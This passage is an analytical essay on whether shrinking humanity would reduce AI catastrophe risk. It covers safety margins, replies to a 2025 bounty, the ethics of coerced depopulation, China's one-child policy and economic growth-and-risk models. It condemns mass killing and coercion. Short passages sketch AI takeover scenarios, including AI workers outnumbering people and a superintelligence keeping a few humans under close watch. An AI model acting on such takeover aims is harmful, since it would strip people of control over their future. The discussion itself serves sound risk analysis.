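YonatanK also argues that once mass killing had reduced the population to its target, competition would end, and with it the pressure to improve AI. The survivors could then halt further development as unnecessarily risky. But competition ends in his scenario because the winners have no rivals left. If humanity shrank peacefully, rival states could remain, and even two could race to develop AI.

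### Whether the safety margin would widen

Let U be the capability a society needs from its AI to live well, and D the capability at which AI could cause a catastrophe. The safety margin is D − U. YonatanK argues that U falls as population falls, but this widens the margin only if D does not fall by as much.

The numbers in this table are invented, on an arbitrary scale, to show how the result depends on both levels.

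| Society | Needed (U) | Dangerous (D) | Margin (D − U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight billion people | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Eight million with modest needs | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| Eight million with modest needs, but easier to overpower | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| Eight million who still want difficult research, and are easier to overpower | 60 | 45 | −15 |

In the last row, people need AI that could already destroy them.

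D would probably fall. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AI could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people if it rivalled human civilisation in numbers and resources. Today's population would outnumber a hundred million AI workers of ordinary human ability by eighty to one, but those workers would outnumber a population of eight million by more than twelve to one.

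A small society might run far fewer AI workers. But if it had a thousandth of the people and a thousandth of the AI workers, the ratio of AI workers to people would be the same, and perhaps the danger would be too. To lower the ratio, it would have to use less AI per person, which a large society could also do.

U might not fall much either. Eight million people need a thousandth of the food and transport that eight billion need, so they need far fewer machines. But each machine has to be just as capable. A self-driving lorry needs the same skill to get through a snowstorm however many are on the road.

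Research is a harder problem for the argument. A cure for a particular cancer takes the same work however few people have the disease. If it takes 10,000 years of researchers' time, a world of eight billion people with a thousand researchers on the problem would finish in ten years. A world of eight million with the same share of researchers would have one, who would need 10,000 years. People in the small world could give up on the cure or hand the research to AI. But AI that can invent medicines may also be able to help somebody invent a disease, so it is one of the more dangerous kinds of AI to depend on. The small world would also have fewer AI safety researchers.

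The same goes for rare skills. If one person in a million knows how to repair some vital equipment, the large world has 8,000 of them and the small one has eight. When two of the eight retire in the same year, AI will look like a very good replacement. So a small population could easily become more reliant on AI than a large one.

The small society might be safer in one respect. Advanced computer chips depend on specialised suppliers in many countries, and eight million people might be unable to make them. If so, they could no longer build or run powerful AI once the old chips wore out, much as the survivors of Bostrom's easy nukes could no longer build a bomb. This would protect people only as long as they didn't relearn how to make chips or build AI that could run the factories for them.

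YonatanK would probably accept life without the cancer cure. In the bounty thread he writes of "a good, free, peaceful albeit finite life" for which the environment provides everything people need. People who want only that have a wide margin because they need very little from AI, however many of them there are. In 2015 more than seven billion people lived nearly as well as people do now, with hardly any help from AI. A large population can evidently feed and house itself without capable AI, and most of the reasons for wanting such AI, such as faster growth, new medicines and military advantage, would apply to a small population too.

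### Whether few people are easier to govern

Eight million people under one government could make decisions faster than today's 190 or so states can, but this advantage comes from the single government rather than the small population. If the eight million were spread evenly over 190 states, each state would have about 42,000 people, and the states would still have to negotiate with one another.

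A world with a thousandth of the population would spend about the same share of its income on Bostrom's panopticon, because the system would need the same number of sensors and officers per person. In a village, neighbours notice what everyone is doing, so surveillance is hardly necessary, but a population of eight million is far too large for that.

Proposals for monitoring AI often focus on machines. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter hostile to such proposals, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for governments to "track all GPUs sold", meaning the chips that train and run most AI models. Computing power is not distributed in proportion to population. The United States has only about 4% of the world's people but, on the United Nations panel's figures, most of the computing power in the top AI supercomputers. If the population fell and nobody dismantled the data centres, fewer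 people would be available to inspect the same number of chips.

Small numbers can also make supervision worse. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration*, a LessWrong post about research and development, warns that involving fewer people means fewer whistleblowers and less internal scrutiny. It adds that small groups may be easier to coerce or corrupt and more likely to make rash decisions. The post is about teams, not whole populations, but a society of eight million might have only one AI team and few outsiders who understood its work well enough to object.

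The wrong party could also find a small population easy to monitor. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum has imagined a superintelligent AI that keeps a few humans alive as insurance against an emergency it can't handle, and keeps their number low so that they are easy to watch. The author offers this as a bleak picture of survival, in which humans are something like closely managed pets. The AI's reason for keeping the population small is the same as YonatanK's, except that here the AI governs.

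### Replies to the 2025 bounty

In June 2025 YonatanK offered $500 for serious engagement with the danger that a few people will use obedient AI to kill everyone else. He complained that people had come to use "AI risk" to mean almost only loss of control. He wanted them to examine this other danger and give it some weight, even a very low one. Most replies were about his prediction rather than his proposal.

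Mitchell Porter, who received $150, argued that leaders with overwhelming power would probably disarm their rivals instead of exterminating them. Such leaders might permanently strip other nations of advanced technology and leave them to live like peasants. He also thought the leaders would have little time to act, because AI that can act on its own should soon lead to superintelligence, which would rule the world whatever its makers intended.

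This is a good objection to the prediction, since disarmament would give the victors most of the security they wanted without the killing. It is less reassuring about catastrophe in general, because people whom a foreign power permanently barred from advanced technology would lose their say over their future even if they all survived.

Porter also brought up Vernor Vinge's novel *The Peace War*, in which scientists and managers from an American laboratory use a breakthrough in physics to seize power from governments. After most of humanity has died, this group, called the Peace, keeps high technology to itself so that nobody can destroy the world again. The official story blames other scientists for the deaths, but Porter thought the novel hinted that the Peace might have been involved. YonatanK replied that fiction needs conflict, and that rational rulers would avoid the oppression that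 produces rebels. Still, if the small humanity he proposes is to use only carefully selected technology, someone has to stop people from using the rest.

The commenter Mars_Will_Be_Ours took the prediction more seriously than Porter did, and rated the danger about equal to that of a misaligned superintelligence. The commenter thought rivalry among the world's elites made the killing less likely, because a major nation would object or pursue a different strategy. If so, reducing the number of powerful actors could remove one of the main protections against mass killing.

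Seth Herd, who has written about AI that obeys one person, agreed that people neglect this risk but regarded it as a "mild s-risk". The term "s-risk" usually means a risk of enormous suffering, but Herd and Porter use it more loosely for futures in which humanity survives but something has gone badly wrong. Herd expected a ruler who killed most of humanity to rebuild civilisation, probably quickly. He thought the new world might well contain more joy than suffering, but still called the outcome "a real catastrophe". If he is right about the rebuilding, the population might not stay small for long, and any safety from its small size would be temporary.

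YonatanK objected to how Herd weighed these outcomes. He thought that people who consider themselves unusually rational might come to feel entitled to choose between extreme outcomes for everyone else. He said this could easily lead them to hide the possible deaths of billions from the public to win its help in preventing extinction. Herd had not proposed this, but the worry applies to anyone who would decide how many people the world should contain.

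Alexey Turchin compared the danger to ageing, which will also kill him, his friends and his relatives. He saw the value of future generations as the only difference. YonatanK answered that most people don't think of ageing as a risk, but care very much about whether someone kills them and their families. This seems right, because murder takes decades of life from a child that ageing would have left her and, unlike ageing, wrongs her.

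Turchin then explained that he opposed killing anyone now alive and wanted a benevolent AI that would give immortality to everyone, including people already dead. YonatanK pressed him on what he would do if nobody could find a way to build it without risking the massacre, and Turchin repeated that he wanted the benevolent AI. He received $175, which YonatanK said was for "valuable forthrightness" rather than effort. Turchin's wish is an example of a need that doesn't shrink with population, because eight million people who wanted to live forever would need AI as capable as eight billion would.

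Chris Leong said he was unsure what the bounty was asking for, and contributed arguments from an email exchange with Nielsen. He thought that imperfect defences only delay catastrophe, whereas an aligned superintelligence could provide much better ones. This need not involve a dictatorship, since countries might build the AI together or rival factions might merge their systems. A "minimal singleton" might prevent catastrophic risks and otherwise leave humanity alone. Leong called most of these ideas weak individually but decent collectively.

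YonatanK did not answer him in the thread, but a warning in the bounty post could serve as a reply. It says that people who invest in alignment without considering what obedient AI could destroy might be complicit in genocide. Leong's minimal singleton would be safe only if its builders gave up the chance to use it for anything else. If they did, it would protect people without requiring the population to fall.

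### Killing and coercion

Killing most of humanity to prevent an AI catastrophe would itself be a catastrophe. It would cause nearly all the deaths it was supposed to prevent, and the survivors would be ruled by the people who did the killing.

Reducing eight billion people to eight million by killing would cause 7.992 billion deaths. If AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths from doing nothing would be four billion, about half as many. Killing would lead to fewer expected deaths than doing nothing only if extinction were otherwise more than 99.9% likely, and even then only if the killing removed almost all of the danger.

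Protecting future generations would not justify killing most of humanity, even if future people matter enormously, because anyone powerful enough to do so would almost certainly be powerful enough to shut down the dangerous AI projects instead. Future generations are still the strongest argument for the killing, since extinction would prevent them from existing and they could far outnumber people alive today. YonatanK sees no need to compare the value of the two outcomes, since he thinks people should refuse the technology that makes both possible.

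A more basic objection would hold even if the arithmetic supported the plan. The victims would have done nothing to lose their right to life, and nobody has the authority to trade their lives for other people's safety. YonatanK describes himself as a "Rawlsian by temperament", after the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know what position they would hold in society. Hardly anyone in that situation would agree to a plan that killed 999 people in every thousand.

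Coerced birth control is a lesser wrong than murder, but still a grave one. A government that sterilises a woman against her will, or forces her to end a pregnancy, violates her body for the sake of a population target. It also has to decide whose children will not be born, and it will probably treat the people with the least power badly.

A couple who choose to have one child or none do not wrong anyone in this way. If humanity shrank because billions of people freely made that choice, the decline might still cause hardship, such as too few young people to care for the old, but nobody would have been coerced. Governments can support the choice by making contraception available and keeping girls in school. Some policies are harder to classify. People are free to ignore a small tax break for childless couples, but not a fine of several years' wages.

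Some people want a smaller human population for reasons unrelated to AI. *Longtermism animals and depopulation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a moderate and stable low population would be best for the welfare of humans and animals. Anyone who agrees can support voluntary family planning whether or not it makes AI safer.

It is difficult to keep a population at a fixed low target by voluntary means. If eight million people had three surviving children per couple, their descendants would number about eight billion again after seventeen generations. The planners would have to abandon the target or start forcing people to have fewer children. In *Winners take how much*, YonatanK says that keeping to an agreed population size would be far less onerous than making everyone hold the same beliefs. That may be true for the people who make the agreement, but their grandchildren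 would have to keep to it too, and some would want large families.

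## China's one-child policy as a test of reducing a population to avert a forecast disaster

In the early 1970s China's government began forcing families to limit how many children they had. From 1980 to 2015 it limited most couples to one, partly because a small group of scientists had predicted that a larger population would be ruinous. No government has made a larger attempt to reduce a population, so the policy is good evidence of how fast a population could be reduced and of what can go wrong when a few powerful people trust a forecast.

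### Song Jian's projections

Song Jian was a missile engineer who had trained in the Soviet Union and specialised in cybernetics, the study of how to control machines. He was a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser, according to UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010). In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh describes Song as the one-child policy's scientific architect, who adapted work by the Club of Rome between 1978 and 1980. The Club of Rome was the international group behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which warned that growing populations and industries would exhaust the planet's resources.

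A population projection starts with the number of people at each age. The demographer applies a death rate to each age and a birth rate to women of childbearing age to get next year's population, then repeats the calculation. An engineer can also work backwards from a chosen population size and date to the birth rate required, much as he might calculate the thrust needed to bring a missile to its target. Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that Song "treated people like missiles", and that his data were flimsy because China had no reliable population figures at the time.

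Song's group claimed that China's ideal population in about 2080 would be 700 million or less. China already had nearly a billion people, and the group calculated that it could reach the target only if women averaged closer to one child than two. Even a correct calculation of how to reach 700 million couldn't establish that it was the right number. Song won the argument against a critic, Liang Zhongtang, who said in important meetings that many rural families found it unthinkable to have just one child.

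Accounts differ on how much Song mattered. According to the publisher's description of Greenhalgh's *Just One Child*, a handful of aerospace engineers hijacked the policy. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) puts more weight on the Party's leaders, who wanted faster growth in income per person and were considering a one-child rule by 1978. Chen Muhua, the official in charge of birth planning, pushed hard for it. On this account, Song gave the leaders a scientific-sounding reason to do what they were already inclined to do.

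### Enforcement

Officials were forcing people to have fewer children well before 1980. In the 1970s, under the slogan "later, longer, fewer", they told couples to marry late, wait at least four years between births and stop at two children in cities or three in the countryside. Local birth planning workers kept records of women's menstrual cycles. They harassed women with unauthorised pregnancies until they agreed to abortions, and threatened to deny their babies the registration needed for rations and school.

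The one-child rule made this much worse. In 1983, doctors in China carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations, and fitted 17.8 million intrauterine devices. In 1984 the government relaxed the rule a little and began to let most rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. Later it made local Party secretaries responsible for meeting birth targets. Under the "one-veto rule", an official who missed the target could lose a promotion or his job, even if the local economy was doing well.

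Officials were still forcing women to have abortions in the policy's last years. In 2012 a photograph of Feng Jianmei, lying in hospital beside the daughter whom officials had made her abort at seven months, spread across the Chinese internet. In 2013 the government announced that couples could have two children if either parent was an only child, and in October 2015 it announced a two-child limit for everyone.

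Many couples who were allowed only one or two children also made sure they had a son, often by aborting girls. In 2025, 111.5 boys were still born for every 100 girls, compared with a normal range of 103 to 107, according to *中国人口出生率再次回落，新生男孩仍比女孩多* (2026) from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. The policy isn't the only cause, since parents in some countries without birth limits also select sons.

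### How many births the policy prevented

A country's fertility rate is the number of children an average woman would have if current birth rates at each age continued throughout her life. At about 2.1, the replacement level, each generation is as large as the one before it. China's rate fell from nearly six in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade, and to perhaps 1.4 or 1.5 by 2015. About 70% of the fall between 1970 and 2015 therefore came before the one-child rule.

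After an initial drop in 1980, fertility rose again and fluctuated for most of the decade, partly because officials concentrated on the number of children and neglected the age of marriage. A new marriage law also made it easier to marry young, and the average age at first marriage fell by about two years. Fertility began its lasting fall below replacement only towards 1990.

The government's claim that the policy prevented 400 million births comes from a study for its own birth planning commission in the late 1990s. The researchers drew a straight line through China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998 and counted the gap between the line and actual births as births prevented. This gave 338 million. Officials later raised the total to 400 million and moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, so that the one-child policy was credited with births prevented in the 1970s.

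Whyte and colleagues compared China with 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 but no compulsory birth control. The straight-line projection for China in 1998 was 28.4 births per thousand people, but the actual rate was 15.6. The average in the 16 countries was 22.0, which suggests that about half of this difference would have occurred without compulsion. Whyte and colleagues think the share would have been larger, because China's economy grew much faster than those of the other countries.

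The effect may still have been large. Gizmodo's *Did China's one-child policy actually reduce population* reports that some experts put the number nearer 100 million. But the article *One-child policy* notes that applying the critics' own alternative birth rates to the whole programme since the 1970s gives an effect far above 400 million. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to credit the one-child rule or the campaign before it.

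Whichever estimate is right, China's population did not shrink for four decades. The 1982 census counted 1.008 billion people, and the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) reports 1.405 billion at the end of 2025.

### Demographic momentum

The population kept growing because China had so many young people, an effect demographers call demographic momentum. Imagine a country where everybody has children at about 30 and dies at 90. Women have had four children each, so every generation is twice the size of the one before. There are 10 million people over 60, 20 million between 30 and 60, and 40 million under 30, which makes 70 million in all.

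Now suppose fertility falls overnight to 1.8 children per woman, below the replacement level of two in this simplified country. Over the next 30 years, the 40 million young people have 36 million children, and the 10 million oldest people die. The population still rises to 96 million, because the new generation is far larger than the one that died. The last column shows what would happen if each woman had one child instead.

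| Years after the fall | Population at 1.8 children per woman | Population at one child per woman |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 million | 70 million |
| 30 | 96 million | 80 million |
| 60 | 108 million | 70 million |
| 90 | 98 million | 35 million |
| 120 | 88 million | 18 million |

Even with one child per woman, the country is no smaller after 60 years than when it started. After that it shrinks very fast.

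China has followed roughly this course. Its population began to shrink only in 2022, about three decades after fertility fell below replacement, and it fell faster in 2025 than in 2024, according to CommBank's *China's population falls for fourth straight year* (2026). There were 7.92 million births in 2025, 17% fewer than in 2024, and 11.31 million deaths, so the population fell by 3.39 million, or about 0.24%. Anews' *China's marriages plunge nearly 10% in 2026* (2026) reports that marriage registrations dropped 9.8% in the first nine months of 2026. Few Chinese couples have children before they marry, so births will probably fall again in 2027.

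The United Nations expects China to have 633 million people in 2100, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). China may therefore reach Song's target a little late, even though its government now pays people to have children.

### A worldwide one-child rule

Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Human population reduction is not a quick fix for environmental problems*, asked how quickly the world's population could shrink. Like Song's group, they projected a population forward year by year, but they tried several sets of birth and death rates to compare their effects. They started from about 7.1 billion people in 2013.

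| Scenario | World population in 2100 |
|---|---|
| Birth and death rates stay at 2013 levels | 10.4 billion |
| One child per woman by 2100, with falling death rates | about 7 billion |
| One child per woman by 2045, with death rates unchanged | 3.45 billion |
| No births from unintended pregnancies | 7.3 billion |
| Two billion extra deaths in five years from 2056 | 8.4 billion |
| Six billion extra deaths in five years from 2041 | 5.1 billion |

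In the slower one-child scenario, the population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2056 and returns to its 2013 level by the end of the century. It would not reach two billion until 2153. If the scenario's final rate of decline continued, it would take until about 2350 to reach the eight million people YonatanK has in mind.

The results for mass death are less secure because Bradshaw and Brook assumed that fertility would double after the deaths, an exaggerated version of the baby boom after the Second World War, and then decline to its 2013 level by 2100. They admit that the doubling is arbitrary, and without it the population would recover much less. The voluntary option looks better than their title suggests. Preventing unintended pregnancies would leave about three billion fewer people in 2100 than continuing recent trends, and it would give women what they wanted.

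The fastest scenario is already out of date. In it the population never exceeds 7.95 billion, but about 8.3 billion people are alive now, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*. The United Nations now projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and a decline to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). The figure for 2100 is 700 million lower than the UN projected a decade earlier.

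### If AI arrives early or late

Forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, range from a few years to several decades. A catastrophe could become possible before or after AGI, but AGI is the milestone people most often try to predict.

If AI becomes capable of causing a catastrophe as early as 2032, population policy would be too slow to affect the danger. Even in Bradshaw and Brook's fastest scenario, the population would still be growing then. If nobody in China had another child from now on, deaths at the 2025 rate would make the country about 5% smaller after six years, and the children not born would all have been under six. A fall in births takes about twenty years to reduce the number of adults who could misuse AI, and longer to reduce the number of experienced biologists.

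If dangerous AI arrives in 2100, there is time for the population to shrink first. To bring it down to 3.45 billion, about a third of what the United Nations expects, women everywhere would have to average one child each from 2045 onwards. That is fewer than Chinese women were having in 2015, after more than 40 years of compulsion. Yet cutting the number of would-be attackers by two-thirds would remove only about 12% of the risk under the earlier rough calculation, in which devastating civilisation could take anywhere from one to 8,000 attackers.

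In the longer run, the world's population may shrink without anyone planning it. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term population projections*, calculate that unless fertility rises back towards replacement, the period with more than two billion people alive will last only about 400 years. It began in the 1920s, so it would end around the 2320s. If AI stayed harmless until then, humanity could become much smaller without a one-child rule, but anyone who expects this would need to explain what would keep AI harmless for three centuries.

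A shrinking society may also want more AI as its population falls. Antena 3's *În China, populația de peste 65 de ani o depășește pe cea* reports that China now has more people over 65 than children under 15, and somebody has to do the work of the people who retire. The demographer Frank Swiaczny, quoted in Rhein-Zeitung, suggests automation and AI as partial remedies for such shortages. Chinese factories made 773,000 industrial robots in 2025, 28% more than the year before. They would probably have made many with a younger workforce too, but one would not expect this growth if a falling population reduced a country's need for capable machines. A smaller population would also have fewer researchers to work on defences.

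### What the policy's defenders say

The Chinese Communist Party credits the policy with helping the country grow rich. *One-child policy* adds that more women could take jobs, and that some girls got more schooling because they had no brothers to compete with. Supporters abroad have stressed the policy's benefit to the climate. In 2014 *The Economist* ranked it fourth among the actions that had done most to slow global warming, relying on a Chinese government estimate of the emissions avoided.

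China today has twice as many people as Song's group thought ideal, and produces about $14,000 per person a year. This doesn't prove that the group was wrong about the danger. A defender could argue that China escaped disaster because of the policy, and that without it there would be hundreds of millions more people to feed. We can't test that argument, because we can't observe how China would have fared over the last 45 years without the policy.

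The comparison with China's neighbours is the better argument against the policy. South Korea and other East Asian societies also reached very low fertility, through economic growth and voluntary birth planning. Since fertility in China had already halved by 1980, the government could have kept a two-child limit and waited to see what happened. That limit would still have been coercive, and wrong for the reasons given earlier, but far fewer women would have been coerced.

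### A confident model and a slow correction

The leaders who adopted the rule could impose it on a billion people without winning an election or persuading a court, which made it easy to adopt and hard to correct. Officials whose careers depended on birth targets had little reason to report that the targets were doing harm, and the commission that ran the programme also sponsored the estimate of its success. Fertility was below replacement by about 1990. In 2000 an international group of researchers began asking the government to relax the limits, but the government kept the one-child rule for another 15 years. It had made the 1984 concession to rural families much faster, perhaps because resistance to the original rule was so obvious.

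Births did not recover after China ended the one-child policy. The birth rate in 2025 was the lowest since at least 1949, and Fortune's *China birth rate hits lowest since 1949 in blow to baby drive* (2026) attributes the shortage of potential mothers partly to the policy. By July 2026, that year's childcare subsidies had reached 25 million people.

This is a reason to be wary of any small group that wants sweeping powers because its model predicts a catastrophe, including a group worried about AI. But it is only one case, and democracies can also be slow to correct mistakes. Limiting AI also differs from limiting births, which required the Chinese state to monitor hundreds of millions of women and violate the bodies of many of them. A government could limit advanced AI by inspecting data centres and chip factories, without interfering in family life.

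China could also have waited without much harm, because populations change slowly and five more years of data would have shown whether fertility was still falling. Waiting five years could be disastrous if a dangerous AI system were close to completion, so governments may have to act on AI with weaker evidence than they should demand before restricting births. The evidence about AI is also weaker, because nobody can calculate when a system will become uncontrollable as reliably as Song's group could calculate how births and deaths change a population.

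## Economic models of population, research and catastrophic risk

Song's group projected China's population without modelling what its people would invent. Economists who study long-run growth start with invention because new ideas are the main reason one generation is richer than the last. In the standard model, which draws heavily on the work of the economist Charles Jones, a smaller world population has fewer researchers and therefore invents more slowly. That would delay both dangerous technologies and the defences against them.

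### How population affects invention

The ideas equation is

ΔA = θ × R^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, and ΔA is the amount that researchers add to it in a year. R is the number of researchers, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets how productive they are. λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, but if it is 0.5, they produce only about 1.4 times as many. φ (phi) describes how old ideas affect the search for new ones. They help if φ is positive, while a negative φ means the easy discoveries have been made and the remaining ones are harder.

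If a fixed share of people do research, R rises and falls with population. As long as φ is below 1, steady growth then requires a growing population. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) reports Jones's view that about half of American growth per person since the 1950s came from temporary boosts such as longer schooling. If the rest depends entirely on population growth, only about 0.3% growth per person a year can be counted on in the long run.

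Suppose a cheap weapon of mass destruction is 1,000 ideas away and the defence against it is 1,200 ideas away. For simplicity, let λ be 1 and φ be zero. A society that produces 100 ideas a year gets the weapon after ten years and the defence after twelve. A society with a tenth of the people gets the weapon after 100 years and the defence after 120. The smaller society is safe for ninety more years, but is then exposed for twenty years instead of two.

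If the risk during exposure is 1% a year in both societies, the large one has a 2% chance of catastrophe and the small one 18%. But the small society might also have a tenth as many attackers, and so a tenth of the yearly risk. Its chance of catastrophe over twenty years at 0.1% a year would then also be 2%, so a smaller population would delay the danger without reducing it.

The population claim is stronger if large research communities duplicate a lot of work. With λ at 0.5, the small society invents about a third as fast as the large one and is exposed for only about six years, at a total risk of 0.6%. But this still assumes that risk falls in proportion to the number of attackers, which favors the claim if one attacker might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

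### Risks that build up and risks met once

Some risks accumulate over time. Each year that rival states keep nuclear weapons brings another chance of nuclear war. Other risks arise once, at a transition such as the launch of the first superintelligence.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares the risk of building superintelligence sooner with the other risks humanity would face during a delay. It puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 50% if somebody had built a superintelligence that year, and guesses that each further year of AI safety research would lower this by one percentage point. A year's delay would add only about 0.0001 percentage points of risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes, and about 0.001 percentage points from nuclear war. On these very uncertain figures, delay is clearly safer. The strongest reason for hurrying would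 be to get help from a safe superintelligence before people develop other dangerous technologies, especially synthetic biology.

The answer can easily change with the numbers. The table below uses invented figures and assumes that a background risk accumulates until the transition to superintelligence, which then ends that risk. Each cell gives the total chance of catastrophe.

| Background risk per year | Transition in 20 years, at 20% risk | AI slowed: transition in 40 years, at 10% risk | Half as many researchers: transition in 40 years, at 20% risk |
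|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 21.6% | 13.5% | 23.1% |
| 1% | 34.6% | 39.8% | 46.5% |

Slowing AI is safer when the background risk is low, but when it is high, the extra twenty years of exposure add more risk than better preparation removes.

The last column matters most for the population claim. If governments slow AI while safety researchers carry on, the researchers get twenty more years of work done. If the world instead has half as many researchers of every kind, AI takes twice as long to arrive, and they have done the same amount of safety work by then. The transition is no safer, and the world is exposed to the background risk for twice as long. If halving the population also halves the background risk, the totals are almost exactly the same as in the first column, so the smaller population still brings no gain.

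Some preparation depends on how much time is available rather than on the number of researchers. Diplomats may need a decade to negotiate a treaty, however many scientists there are, and slower technological progress would give them that decade.

### Clancy's one-year pause

Clancy asks whether people would be better off if science stopped for a year. He considers the danger from engineered viruses, not AI. In his model, the world at some point, perhaps around 2038, enters a "time of perils" in which small groups can make viruses far deadlier than natural ones. From then on, everyone's yearly chance of dying is higher by d. A pause would delay the time of perils by a year, but science would make no discoveries during the pause.

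He first imagines a parent who cares equally about a child and a grandchild. Avoiding a year of danger raises the child's chance of surviving by d, and the grandchild's chance of being born by the same amount. But a year of science would raise the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing by about 0.386%, with 0.125% from higher income and 0.261% from better health. The parent is weighing that gain to one life against a risk of d to each of two lives, and so should want the pause only if d is above about 0.2%.

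Clancy's full model adds up the wellbeing of everyone from now on. During the time of perils the population follows

n(t) = (1 + s) × (1 − d) × n(t − 1)

where n(t) is the number of people alive in year t and s is the normal growth rate, which he sets at 0.6%. A pause slows medical progress and eventually lowers s to 0.5967%. This tiny difference compounds for centuries. The effect starts late, because Clancy estimates that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to reach the average person. A virus would go round the world in weeks or months.

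The break-even value of d is about 0.15% a year, equivalent to attacks that kill 1% of humanity every six and a half years. The simple model counts people who are never born as a loss, which many readers will dispute, so Clancy built a second version with a fixed number of births. In that version, the estimated value of science fell by about four-fifths, but the break-even d fell only to 0.13%.

He estimated the actual danger from a forecasting tournament with up to 89 superforecasters, people with good records on short-term questions, and 14 biosecurity experts. The superforecasters' answers imply a d of 0.0021%, and the experts' imply 0.0385%. Both are well below break-even, so on these figures the pause would do more harm than good.

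Accounting for the risk of extinction changes this conclusion. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk of about 0.023%, more than 140 times the superforecasters' figure. On the experts' figure, a pause is worthwhile if the long-run future is worth more than 100 to 500 years of the world's present wellbeing. On the superforecasters' figure, the threshold is roughly 20,000 to 90,000 years. Clancy trusts the superforecasters more. He also thinks the crucial discoveries may already have been made, and that faster science might end the time of perils sooner. He puts the chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk at about 6%.

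A permanently smaller research workforce would be like a partial pause repeated every year, so Clancy's figures count against shrinking the population to slow science. They can't show whether having fewer attackers would make a smaller population safer, because d in his model does not depend on population size.

His result also depends on AI not transforming the world too soon. He assumes a 2% chance each year that past trends stop being a guide to the future, mostly because of AI. That leaves a 22% chance that the trends last the 74 years before today's science yields benefits. If the yearly chance were 10%, that chance would fall to about 0.04%, but the chance of reaching the time of perils under present trends would still be one in five. The benefits would nearly vanish, while much of the danger would remain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects forecasts of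 when AI will be able to do all economically valuable work better than people. They range from 2027 to 2047, and if they are roughly right, 2% is too low.

### When faster growth lowers total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that people who care about long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. Their hazard rate, δ (delta), is the chance of an existential catastrophe per unit of time. Add it up over the whole future to get X, the cumulative risk. The probability that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is

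e^(−X)

If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, X is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain. Even a constant rate of 0.1% a year leaves only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. So humanity can have a long future only if the present danger is temporary, in which case it helps to get through it quickly. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would remove ten years of risk. A disaster that returned the world to 1924 might make it safer for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

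This reasoning works only if later technology really is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason why it might be. Let A now stand for the most that society could consume with its technology, and x for the share it does consume, with the rest given up for safety. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ sets the general level of danger, α is how strongly technology raises the danger and β is how strongly restraint lowers it. Another number, γ (gamma), measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If γ is above 1, a rich society gains little from still more goods but has a great deal to lose, so it spends heavily on safety. The hazard rate rises while society is poor and falls once it is rich enough. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve.

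In their simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years. The chance of surviving indefinitely is 65%, and a ten-year leap in technology would raise it by only about 0.7 percentage points.

The result holds only if γ is above 1 and β is larger than α, so that a society that put all its new wealth into safety would become safer. Most importantly, somebody has to choose the safety policy well on behalf of everyone. Two laboratories racing to build superintelligence are not in a position to do this, and neither is a government that learns about a danger after the technology has spread.

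The acceleration must also extend to protective policies and tools. In one of their examples, these improve on a fixed timetable while everything else speeds up, and the chance of survival drops from above zero to zero. AI could cause this imbalance if it sped up engineering more than lawmaking.

Finally, the risk must come from having a technology rather than from introducing it. If each invention carries a one-time risk of fixed size, inventing it sooner doesn't change that risk, and never inventing it avoids the risk altogether. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that without good policy, the effect of acceleration on this kind of risk is ambiguous. The abstract of their 2025 version is more qualified than the earlier abstract. It describes a risk-minimising rate of growth that is "typically positive and may easily be high", so growth above that rate could still be too fast.

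Aschenbrenner's original 2020 paper identified a case in which catastrophe may be unavoidable, where a larger economy creates much more risk and the returns to research fall quickly. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a more immediate problem. One commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years when people usually discuss AI risk over the next 20 to 100. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* thought the case for speeding up growth probably failed if risk peaked high enough, as it might with AGI. This worry is fair because a society has to survive the peak to become rich enough to pay for safety.

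Population matters here because the growth of technology in the ideas equation depends on the number of researchers. If that number is constant, A grows in proportion to time raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). Under the simulation's values, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's condition for possible survival is that A grows faster than the fifth power of time. That requires φ to be above 0.8, which means that each doubling of the stock of ideas makes researchers at least 74% more productive. If the number of researchers falls by a steady percentage every year, technology approaches a ceiling and the hazard rate never reaches zero.

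In this model, a population that settled at a low level might never escape the danger, and one that kept shrinking certainly wouldn't. But a catastrophe could take a very long time to happen, because the hazard at a low level of technology could be tiny. The model also has no term for the number of possible attackers. If the hazard shrank along with the population, cumulative risk could stay finite even without new technology, but a population that shrank forever would die out anyway.

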